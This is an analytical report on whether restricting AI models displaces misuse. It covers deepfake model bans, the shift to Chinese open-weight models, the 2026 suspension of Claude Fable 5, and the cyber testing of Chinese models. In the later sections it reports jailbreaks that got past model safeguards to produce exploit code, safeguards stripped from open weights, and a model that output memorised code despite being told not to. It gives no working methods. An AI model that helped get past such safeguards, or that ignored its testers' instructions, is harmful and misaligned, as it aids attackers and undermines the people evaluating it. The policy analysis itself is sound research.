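The pressure on Civitai came mainly from card payment processors, which have leverage because a website has few other ways to take money from ordinary customers. In the spring of 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content and real people to satisfy its payment processor, which cut it off anyway. Civitai announced a ban on models of real people on May 22. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban a condition of continuing talks with new payment partners, and also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week.

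Civitai's ban went well beyond the American Take It Down Act, because it covered every real person and even harmless pictures. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it doesn't penalise people for making or sharing the models. It also gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removing such images on request, as Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) explains.

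The ban seems to have hurt the people it was aimed at, at least at first. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of nonconsensual images who complained of being affected, and a member of a group trying to save the models who said that many thousands of them could no longer be backed up. But Maiberg expected the disruption to be temporary, because the original creators could upload their models to other sites.

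Some copying had begun a month earlier. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for purposes, mostly sexual, that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai announced stricter content rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day an archive added a large batch of models from Civitai. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were moving to a less moderated site. The one-day surge could also mean that a few people copied the models in bulk while the developers stayed on Civitai. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

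### Why the re-uploads don't give a displacement rate

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, a figure from the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, and that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. 5,000 is 10 percent of 50,000 and 14 percent of the 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues found, but neither percentage is the displacement rate *d*.

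The figure of 5,000 is a minimum for one website. The reporter found the copies by starting from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, and didn't count copies on other sites or in private collections. The two totals for Civitai also differ because Hawkins and colleagues counted models that carried a "Celebrity" tag before the ban, while Wagner and Cetinic counted models that disappeared after it.

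A larger problem is that these are counts of files, while *d* is a share of activity. The models Hawkins and colleagues found had about 430 downloads each on average, but a few popular ones may have accounted for most of the total. Suppose 10 percent of the models produced 80 percent of the abusive images. If archivists saved and re-uploaded those models, most of the abuse could continue. If they did the same with a random 10 percent, only about a tenth of it could.

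Anyone who had downloaded a model before the ban could also keep using it, even if nobody re-uploaded it. But a re-uploaded model replaces the original only if people use it, and the copies on Hugging Face had generic names such as "Test model", so a casual visitor wouldn't have known whom they imitated. To calculate *d*, researchers would need to know how many images people made with these models before the ban and how many they made afterwards with copies or substitutes, but nobody has counted either.

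### Sharing on 4chan after the ban

Two studies of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, give some idea of what people did after the ban. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a community that makes sexual images of real people. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, two months after the ban, which the paper describes as possible displacement.

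The rise in sharing in July is weak evidence that the ban had an effect, because the data begin on June 9, after the ban, and so can't show how much sharing was normal before it. The June total also covers only 22 days, which could make the July increase look larger than it was. If the ban did cause the rise, the effect was short-lived.

Some users couldn't replace what they had lost. One wrote in July that people now had to make new celebrity models privately, and that models of two women could not be found. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for somebody else to make an image received one, although their automated method probably missed some replies. Other users learned to make images themselves. Of 71 named users who began doing so during the study, 40 had previously interacted with people who shared instructions or tools.

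*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. It found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, nearly all of them shared through one archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63.0 percent had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still available. These models, about 900 in total, show that deleting a model from a major site doesn't remove it from the internet.

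The researchers counted only links that still worked, so the 63.0 percent doesn't measure how many models survived deletion. If the same 900 models survived, the figure would be 63.0 percent whether hosts had deleted 1,000 others or 50,000. About four in ten of the explicit models didn't imitate a particular person, so Civitai's ban may not have applied to them. Wang and colleagues report that 11.99 percent of models remained available after their original site banned them. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all the models they studied, which would mean about 2,900 remained, or only of those in one archive, which would mean about 1,000.

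People may also have switched to tools that don't need a likeness model. Newer software can alter or animate a single photograph, so it works on people with few pictures online. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 percent of the sexual images and videos in their study depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Much of that difference could come from where researchers looked, since at least one of the sites in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities. Cui and colleagues attribute the change to easier tools and to a forum where people request images of anyone they choose. If the ban led some users to target classmates or colleagues instead of film stars, the danger ratio *k* might be above 1, but no study has tested this.

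### The closure of MrDeepfakes

A better-designed study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2025), examined a different restriction from the same month. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its service. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. The researchers treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effects on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B.

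The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each forum that hosted deepfakes, they weighted other pornographic forums on the same site so that their average followed a similar path before the shock. That average estimates what would have happened to the forum without the shock. To judge whether the gap between a forum and its average was unusual, they repeated the analysis as if each comparison forum had been the affected one. The last column gives the share of forums with a gap at least as large as the real one.

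| Site | Activity | Average weekly change | Share with as large a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posts of fakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| A | New contributors of fakes | +111 | 0.037 |
| B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| B | New contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | 0.018 |
| B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan | Posts on a board for requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

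The rise on site A is large relative to the usual activity in its forum for fakes, which averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study. In a sample of opening posts on 4chan, 86.1 percent were requests for synthetic sexual images of real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity to other sites without reducing it overall.

Their data support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The table gives no evidence that deepfakes became less common on these sites, but several of the increases may have had other causes. Activity on site A began to rise in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or responded to a British online safety deadline that month. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, so activity on its forums was still recovering when the shock came. On site B, some users may have changed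 how they tagged their posts.

The rise at site A is probably too large to be explained by activity moving from MrDeepfakes alone. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week. Even if all of that activity had moved to site A, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months, but probably not by enough to explain the rest. AI video tools were improving quickly in 2025, and a comparison group of mostly ordinary pornography wouldn't reflect the resulting growth. News coverage of the law and the closure may also have attracted new people.

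Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also lacked some of the data needed to estimate a displacement rate. They had no weekly record of activity on MrDeepfakes, so they didn't know how much activity the closure stopped, and they didn't follow its users to other sites. They counted people who posted but not people who only looked, and they had no data from private groups. Their study ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images on request, so it couldn't test that part of the law.

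Displacement is easier to believe in an older case. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. MrDeepfakes opened a week later and became a bigger problem than the forum it replaced had been before the ban.

### Safeguards before release

Developers can act before any copies of their models exist, and only a few developers matter much. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten popular families of open-weight video models. Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94 percent of the explicit videos counted on Civitai and 91 percent of the others, so its lead among explicit videos mostly reflects its general popularity. On 4chan, Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan and 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models.

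Three generations of Stable Diffusion provide a rough test of whether a developer's choices affect misuse. Stability AI trained the first on web data that included pornography, filtered sexual content out of the data for the second, and apparently stopped filtering for the third, SDXL, after users complained. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each on Civitai.

| Generation | Release | Explicit versions | Explicit versions per non-explicit one |
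|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 is weaker evidence that filtering worked than it seems, because the last column shows that the second generation was unpopular for everything. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-explicit versions of the first generation and only 930 of the second. Filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity, since some users said they had abandoned the model because it couldn't produce sexual images.

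Those users could go back to the first generation, which was still available, so the filter probably prevented much less abuse than the table suggests. This is displacement from a safer model to a less safe one from the same company. Going back would have been harder if Stability AI had also filtered the first generation. Kamachee and colleagues argue that early releases matter most because other people build tools and habits around them.

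Filtering also has technical limits, because users can teach a filtered model to make explicit images by training it further. Alibaba says it filtered Wan's training data but gives no details. Researchers are developing stronger protections, and one method made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit material. But none of the ten developers reported testing whether their models stayed safe after somebody deliberately retrained them.

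The main objection to such safeguards, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that one company's care is pointless if a less careful company has already released a similar model. They reply that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and that even a modest obstacle may stop them. They cite research that found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is reasonable for people who would have to set up a model themselves, but weaker for "nudify" apps, because they need little skill to use and one unsafe open model can power many such apps.

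Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. But xAI can still change Grok for all its users, which Alibaba can't do with Wan.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hosting sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication instead of deleting them afterwards. That will be difficult for likeness models, because anybody can make a new one in minutes and, as Maiberg points out, automated checks can't recognise a private person's face. Safeguards in the original image and video models are more practical, because only a few companies make the ones most people build on.

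## The move to Chinese open models and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most widely used open language models are now Chinese. Opponents of release limits treat this as a warning that users will turn to China if American developers withhold models. They could mean that users will switch to existing Chinese models, or that Chinese developers will build riskier models than they otherwise would have. Many users have switched, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with restrictions. The clearest test of a restriction's effect came in June 2026, when a government directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks.

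### The decline of Llama and the rise of Qwen

Scientific papers give a fairly long record of which models people choose. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers and found about 157,000 from between 2023 and June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Authors comparing models tend to include many for completeness, so papers that use only one family are a better guide to what researchers prefer. The table gives each family's share of papers in the first half of 2026.

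| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | OpenAI, US | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta, US | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google, US | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral, France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI, US | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot, China | 0.1% | 4.8% |

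Llama's share peaked at 12.0 percent of single-family papers in 2025 and 58.7 percent of the others in 2024. Its decline explains little of Qwen's rise, because Llama lost 3.4 percentage points among single-family papers, while Qwen rose from almost nothing in 2023 to 22 percent. GPT lost nearly 37 points over the same years, so Qwen's gains probably came mostly from GPT, a closed American model.

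Much of the growth also took place inside China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that among papers using a single model family in 2026, 37.1 percent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link still used other open models twice as often as Chinese ones.

Developers show a similar preference for Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported in March that Qwen had the largest family of modified versions on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000. Chinese models' 41 percent share of downloads there also suggests that developers favor them, but download counts don't show how many customers the models serve.

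Most writers measure actual use with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from dozens of developers through one API. OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31 percent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the last full week of November 2026.

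Chinese models first passed American ones in usage on OpenRouter in late February 2026, according to *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) by CGTN, China's state broadcaster. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reported that they led for a third straight week in March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counts the week that ended on November 22 as the 30th in a row with a Chinese lead, so that run began in the week that ended on May 3. In early December, the three most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Chinese, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth.

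American companies have switched too. Chinese models processed 4.5 percent of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 percent in every week from February 8, 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Park in the news site Forkast. By mid-July the share had reached 58 percent, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

### Why token shares exaggerate the change

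Closed models' weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew about fifteenfold over the year, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Their share fell from 69 to 22 percent because total traffic grew faster, from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion, so the drop doesn't mean that they lost customers. They still received nearly three-quarters of the money that customers spent.

Some models also use more tokens than others to do the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about OpenRouter's traffic, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, uses about 42,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses about 16,000. If each model did half of all tasks, GLM-5.2 would account for 72 percent of the tokens. Free offers distort the count further. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a roughly 150 percent jump in weekly tokens to free versions of two open models, one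 from Tencent and one from the American company Nvidia.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either, since people who pay for a service that makes switching easy are more likely than others to switch. Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI, found that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of those buying any AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb, often named as an adopter of Chinese AI, told CNBC that it mainly uses American models.

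The data may also understate the use of Chinese open models, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data and usually doesn't appear in Ramp's. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely but that much of this use is hard to track.

### The gap between open and closed models

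The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. For AI in general, Mahmood (2026) cites in testimony to Congress a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

The gap between Chinese open models and the best closed models was small by the middle of 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. In June, GLM-5.2 scored about five points below the best closed model. Kimi K3 scored 57 when Moonshot launched it in July, ranking third among all models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows each model's price and the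 cost of running it through the whole index.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $640 |

The committee thinks Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is still within the AI Security Institute's range. The bigger change is that anyone can now download a model with this capability.

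American open models are behind Chinese ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was the highest-scoring open model until Kimi K3, also Chinese, beat every model except two closed ones. The committee concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete at the price and performance customers want.

### Whether American restraint caused the switch

The committee attributes the adoption of Chinese models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. It reached this view after a seven-month investigation that included documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Park's price comparison supports the explanation about cost, since DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens when GPT-5.5 cost $5.00. In June 2026, several American AI companies were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. According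 to DigitalToday, this made customers more aware of their costs, and companies such as Walmart and Uber capped AI use or steered staff toward cheaper models.

None of these causes is a restriction. Llama's weights stayed available, so nobody had to stop using it. Researchers used it less because they preferred newer models.

American companies may still have shown some voluntary restraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, and such companies give safety as one of their reasons. But they also have a commercial motive, since closed models earn most of the money. Usage data can't separate the two motives, but they do suggest that a strong American open model would win back some users. Taboga notes that American labs responded to DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, partly by publishing open models of their own.

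### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 12 directive was a restriction with a clear date. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
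|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| June 13 | Zhipu launches GLM-5.2 |
| June 17 | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

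The launch date for GLM-5.2 comes from Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. *Quantitative Analysis* dates the announcement to June 16 and the return of Fable 5 to July 3. Anthropic's notice and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) both date the return to July 1.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but if they are right, the marginal risk of what the researchers had found was close to zero, and the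 suspension prevented little of the harm that prompted it.

Everyone lost access to Fable at the same time, so we can only compare usage before and after the suspension, without an unaffected group. *Quantitative Analysis* collected OpenRouter's data for each model and calculated weekly shares for eight developers, five of them Chinese (Zhipu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent). The table combines some of the paper's figures.

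| Share of tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The combined share of the five Chinese developers fell by about 1.8 points, as GLM gained 6.7 and the other four lost 8.5. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but these changes look more like customers moving from one Chinese model to another than like customers leaving Anthropic. Developers outside the eight gained almost 5 points. Even if all of these developers were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about 3 points.

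The traffic volumes also limit how much of GLM's growth the suspension could have caused. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of June 9 to 5.63 trillion in the week of June 23, a loss of 0.32 trillion. GLM's traffic grew by about 1.8 trillion. Even if all the traffic Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, it would account for less than a fifth of that growth.

Anthropic would probably have grown if Fable had stayed available, so the real loss may have been larger. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share of the growing market, it would have processed 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 1 trillion more than it did. That shortfall is a little over half of GLM's growth. Unless Fable would have raised Anthropic's share, the customers Anthropic lost probably account for less of GLM's growth than that, because some of them must have gone to OpenAI and others.

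Daily traffic suggests that users responded more to the release of GLM-5.2 than to the loss of Fable. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the suspension, customers sent 50 billion tokens to the older GLM-5.1, down from 63 billion a day before it. Traffic to GLM models jumped on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter. The suspension may have made users more willing to try the new model, but a cheap model that came close to the best closed ones would have attracted plenty of customers anyway.

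These data are rough. The post puts GLM's share at zero before the suspension, although its own daily figures imply about 1 to 2 percent. It counts 29 trillion tokens for the week ending June 15, while DigitalToday reports OpenRouter's own total as 47.1 trillion. The missing traffic could change the shares, but it would reverse the result only if a large share of it went to Chinese models in late June and a much smaller share did before then.

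Two things made it easier for users to stay with American models. Anthropic's other models remained available, as it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so a customer could go back to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Fable had also been available for only three days, so few companies had come to depend on it. But in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, which left users with one fewer American alternative.

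The suspension might have had a slower effect by making American suppliers look unreliable. Shen reported that developers and businesses worldwide were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 46 percent in CNBC's July 7 figures and reached 58 percent by mid-July. This rise is consistent with a loss of trust, but also with a trend that had been under way since 2025. By September, Chinese models were processing almost three times as many tokens as American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), but by then Fable had been back for more than two months and several cheaper Chinese models had appeared.

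### From closed models to open releases

Both suspended models were closed, so the episode is evidence of how users respond when a hosted service disappears. Anthropic could switch off models on its own servers, but, as Khawam points out, no developer has that control over published weights. A limit on open releases would therefore block only new models and leave users with the open models they already had, so it should cause less sudden switching than the loss of Fable did.

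Over a longer period, restricting open weights could cause more displacement than suspending Fable did. Many of Fable's users wanted the best available model and didn't care whether its weights were open, so another closed American model would do. Someone who needs open weights, perhaps to keep medical records on a hospital's own computers, can't switch to a closed service, and the best open models are already Chinese. In the elasticity formula, the share *s* held by unrestricted suppliers is higher among open models than in the whole market, and the displacement rate *d* is probably higher too.

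Limited server capacity can slow the move to open models even when the weights are free. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, other companies can host the model and relieve the shortage.

### Displaced use and displaced development

When a customer switches from Claude to GLM-5.2, AI use shifts, but development shifts only if the restriction leads somebody to train or release a model that they otherwise wouldn't have. This distinction matters because much of the danger from an open model comes from its being available at all. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 whether it has 1 percent of the market or 50 percent.

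Most of the use that moves to Chinese open models is harmless, such as a university's switch to Qwen for a language tutor. But market share affects safety if the new model writes less secure code than the one it replaces or contains hidden flaws, because more users then means more damage. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to compare the models in the same uses, and usage data don't provide that comparison.

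The suspension can't have caused Zhipu to develop GLM-5.2, because training a frontier model takes much longer than a day. Zhipu might have brought the launch forward to take advantage of Fable's absence, but the model was already finished or nearly finished. A restriction could only affect the development of later models, most plausibly by giving foreign developers more money, more user data or a stronger reason to compete.

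Zhipu probably gained little money directly. If GLM-5.2 had received all 1 trillion tokens a week in the generous estimate above, at $1.40 per million it would have brought in $1.4 million a week, or less than $4 million during the suspension. Zhipu would have received less than that, because customers pay much less for text that a model has recently read and because other companies could host GLM-5.2 themselves. The estimate covers only OpenRouter, though, and total sales were higher. By comparison, Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek reported only about $5.6 million for the model underlying R1, though other analysts doubt its figures.

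Investors may have mattered more than customers. Zhipu's share price rose after the suspension, which an analyst quoted by Shen took as a sign that investors saw an opening for the company. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money for the next model. But between July 15 and 17, as Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's fell 17 percent, while futures linked to Anthropic's expected share sale fell less than 2 percent. Taboga warns that other news affected prices in those days, but the pattern suggests that investors saw Chinese labs as each other's closest competitors.

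A restriction could also slow foreign development. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable to build Kimi K3. Beijing rejects such accusations. If they are true, withdrawing an American model deprives Chinese labs of a source of training material, as well as depriving the model's customers of a product.

To tell whether a restriction displaced development, researchers would need to know what developers had planned before it and what they did afterwards. Useful evidence would include earlier release dates, larger training budgets, or weaker safety testing at the labs that gained customers, compared with similar labs that didn't. No study cited here has made that comparison. The usage figures show which models people chose, and they would look much the same if every Chinese lab had kept to the plans it had before June 12.

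## Chinese open-weight developers: their safety practice and what they depend on

The danger ratio *k* determines whether switching from an American open model to a Chinese one makes people less safe. The evidence is strongest for hacking, which governments and security companies tested repeatedly in 2026, and much more limited for other kinds of misuse.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, and found mixed results (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit without an openly malicious reason. It answered sensitive biology questions more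 often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Zhipu published no safeguard results of its own.

Later models' safeguards were no better at preventing exploit work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, 13 simulated attacks to carry out, the model refused none and completed three at least once. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, a competitor,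 but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

These tests mostly compare Chinese open models with American closed ones. CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with all their safeguards on, including separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its own service. An American open model run from downloaded weights would also lack its developer's outside filters. Judging a limit on American open releases therefore requires comparing Chinese models with an American open model such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. No test cited here gives gpt-oss and the recent Chinese models the same cyber requests.

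*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such comparison for biology, OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed about as well. On that measure of ability, *k* was close to 1 in 2025.

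### When safeguards affect the danger ratio

Safeguards matter less once a model's weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Once one person has done this and shared the result, the safeguards restrain only people who don't look for the modified copy.

A simple model shows how much depends on those people. Let *w* be the share of harmful requests that come from users of stripped copies, which refuse nothing. Everyone else uses the original, which refuses a share *a* of harmful requests if it is American and *b* if it is Chinese. If the two models are equally capable,

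*k* = [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)] / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)].

The table assumes that the American model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and the Chinese one 20 percent.

| Requests to stripped copies (*w*) | Harmful requests answered, American model | Harmful requests answered, Chinese model | *k* | A limit fails once *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 84% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 55% | 90% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
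| 80% | 82% | 96% | 1.2 | 0.85 |

Nobody has measured *w*, and it surely differs between kinds of misuse. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate may give up after a refusal, but a criminal group planning to rob a bank won't, so for the most dangerous users *k* depends mainly on what the two models can do.

Refusals can also hinder defenders, which the table doesn't show. Hugging Face's staff found this when they investigated the July break-in. A model that helps attackers build exploits will also help defenders test their own systems.

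### Capability and actual attacks

A less careful developer's model can be less dangerous if it is weaker. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. If the United States had blocked the release of a frontier model's weights, someone who used Kimi K3 instead would have had a worse hacking tool, which would put *k* below 1.

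That protection lasted only weeks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Some test scores may exaggerate what GLM-5.3 could do against unfamiliar software. Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorised in training. It still output memorised code when the testers told it not to. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so the problem affects comparisons with leading American models less than the absolute scores.

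Criminals use Chinese open models. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The harm is serious, but it counts toward *k* only if an American open model would have been less useful to the attacker, which nobody has shown.

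Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of public attribution is only modestly reassuring, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it.

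### Testing before release

OpenAI took more care over gpt-oss than its Chinese rivals did over comparable models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release for extra tests and retrained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

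The extra care helped OpenAI understand what it was releasing, but it did little to control what people did with gpt-oss afterward. They soon published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. OpenAI also decided on the release alone, under its own rules, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did with theirs.

Zhipu and Moonshot have since become more cautious in some respects.

| Release | What the developer did beforehand | What happened or what testers found |
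|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Delayed it and retrained the model for malicious tasks | Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, June 2026) | Published no safeguard results | Never refused in ten exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Released the weights on schedule after the British and American assessment | Safeguards didn't prevent exploit work |
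| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, August 2026) | Held back the weights for two weeks of security tests | Refused none of 13 attack scenarios |

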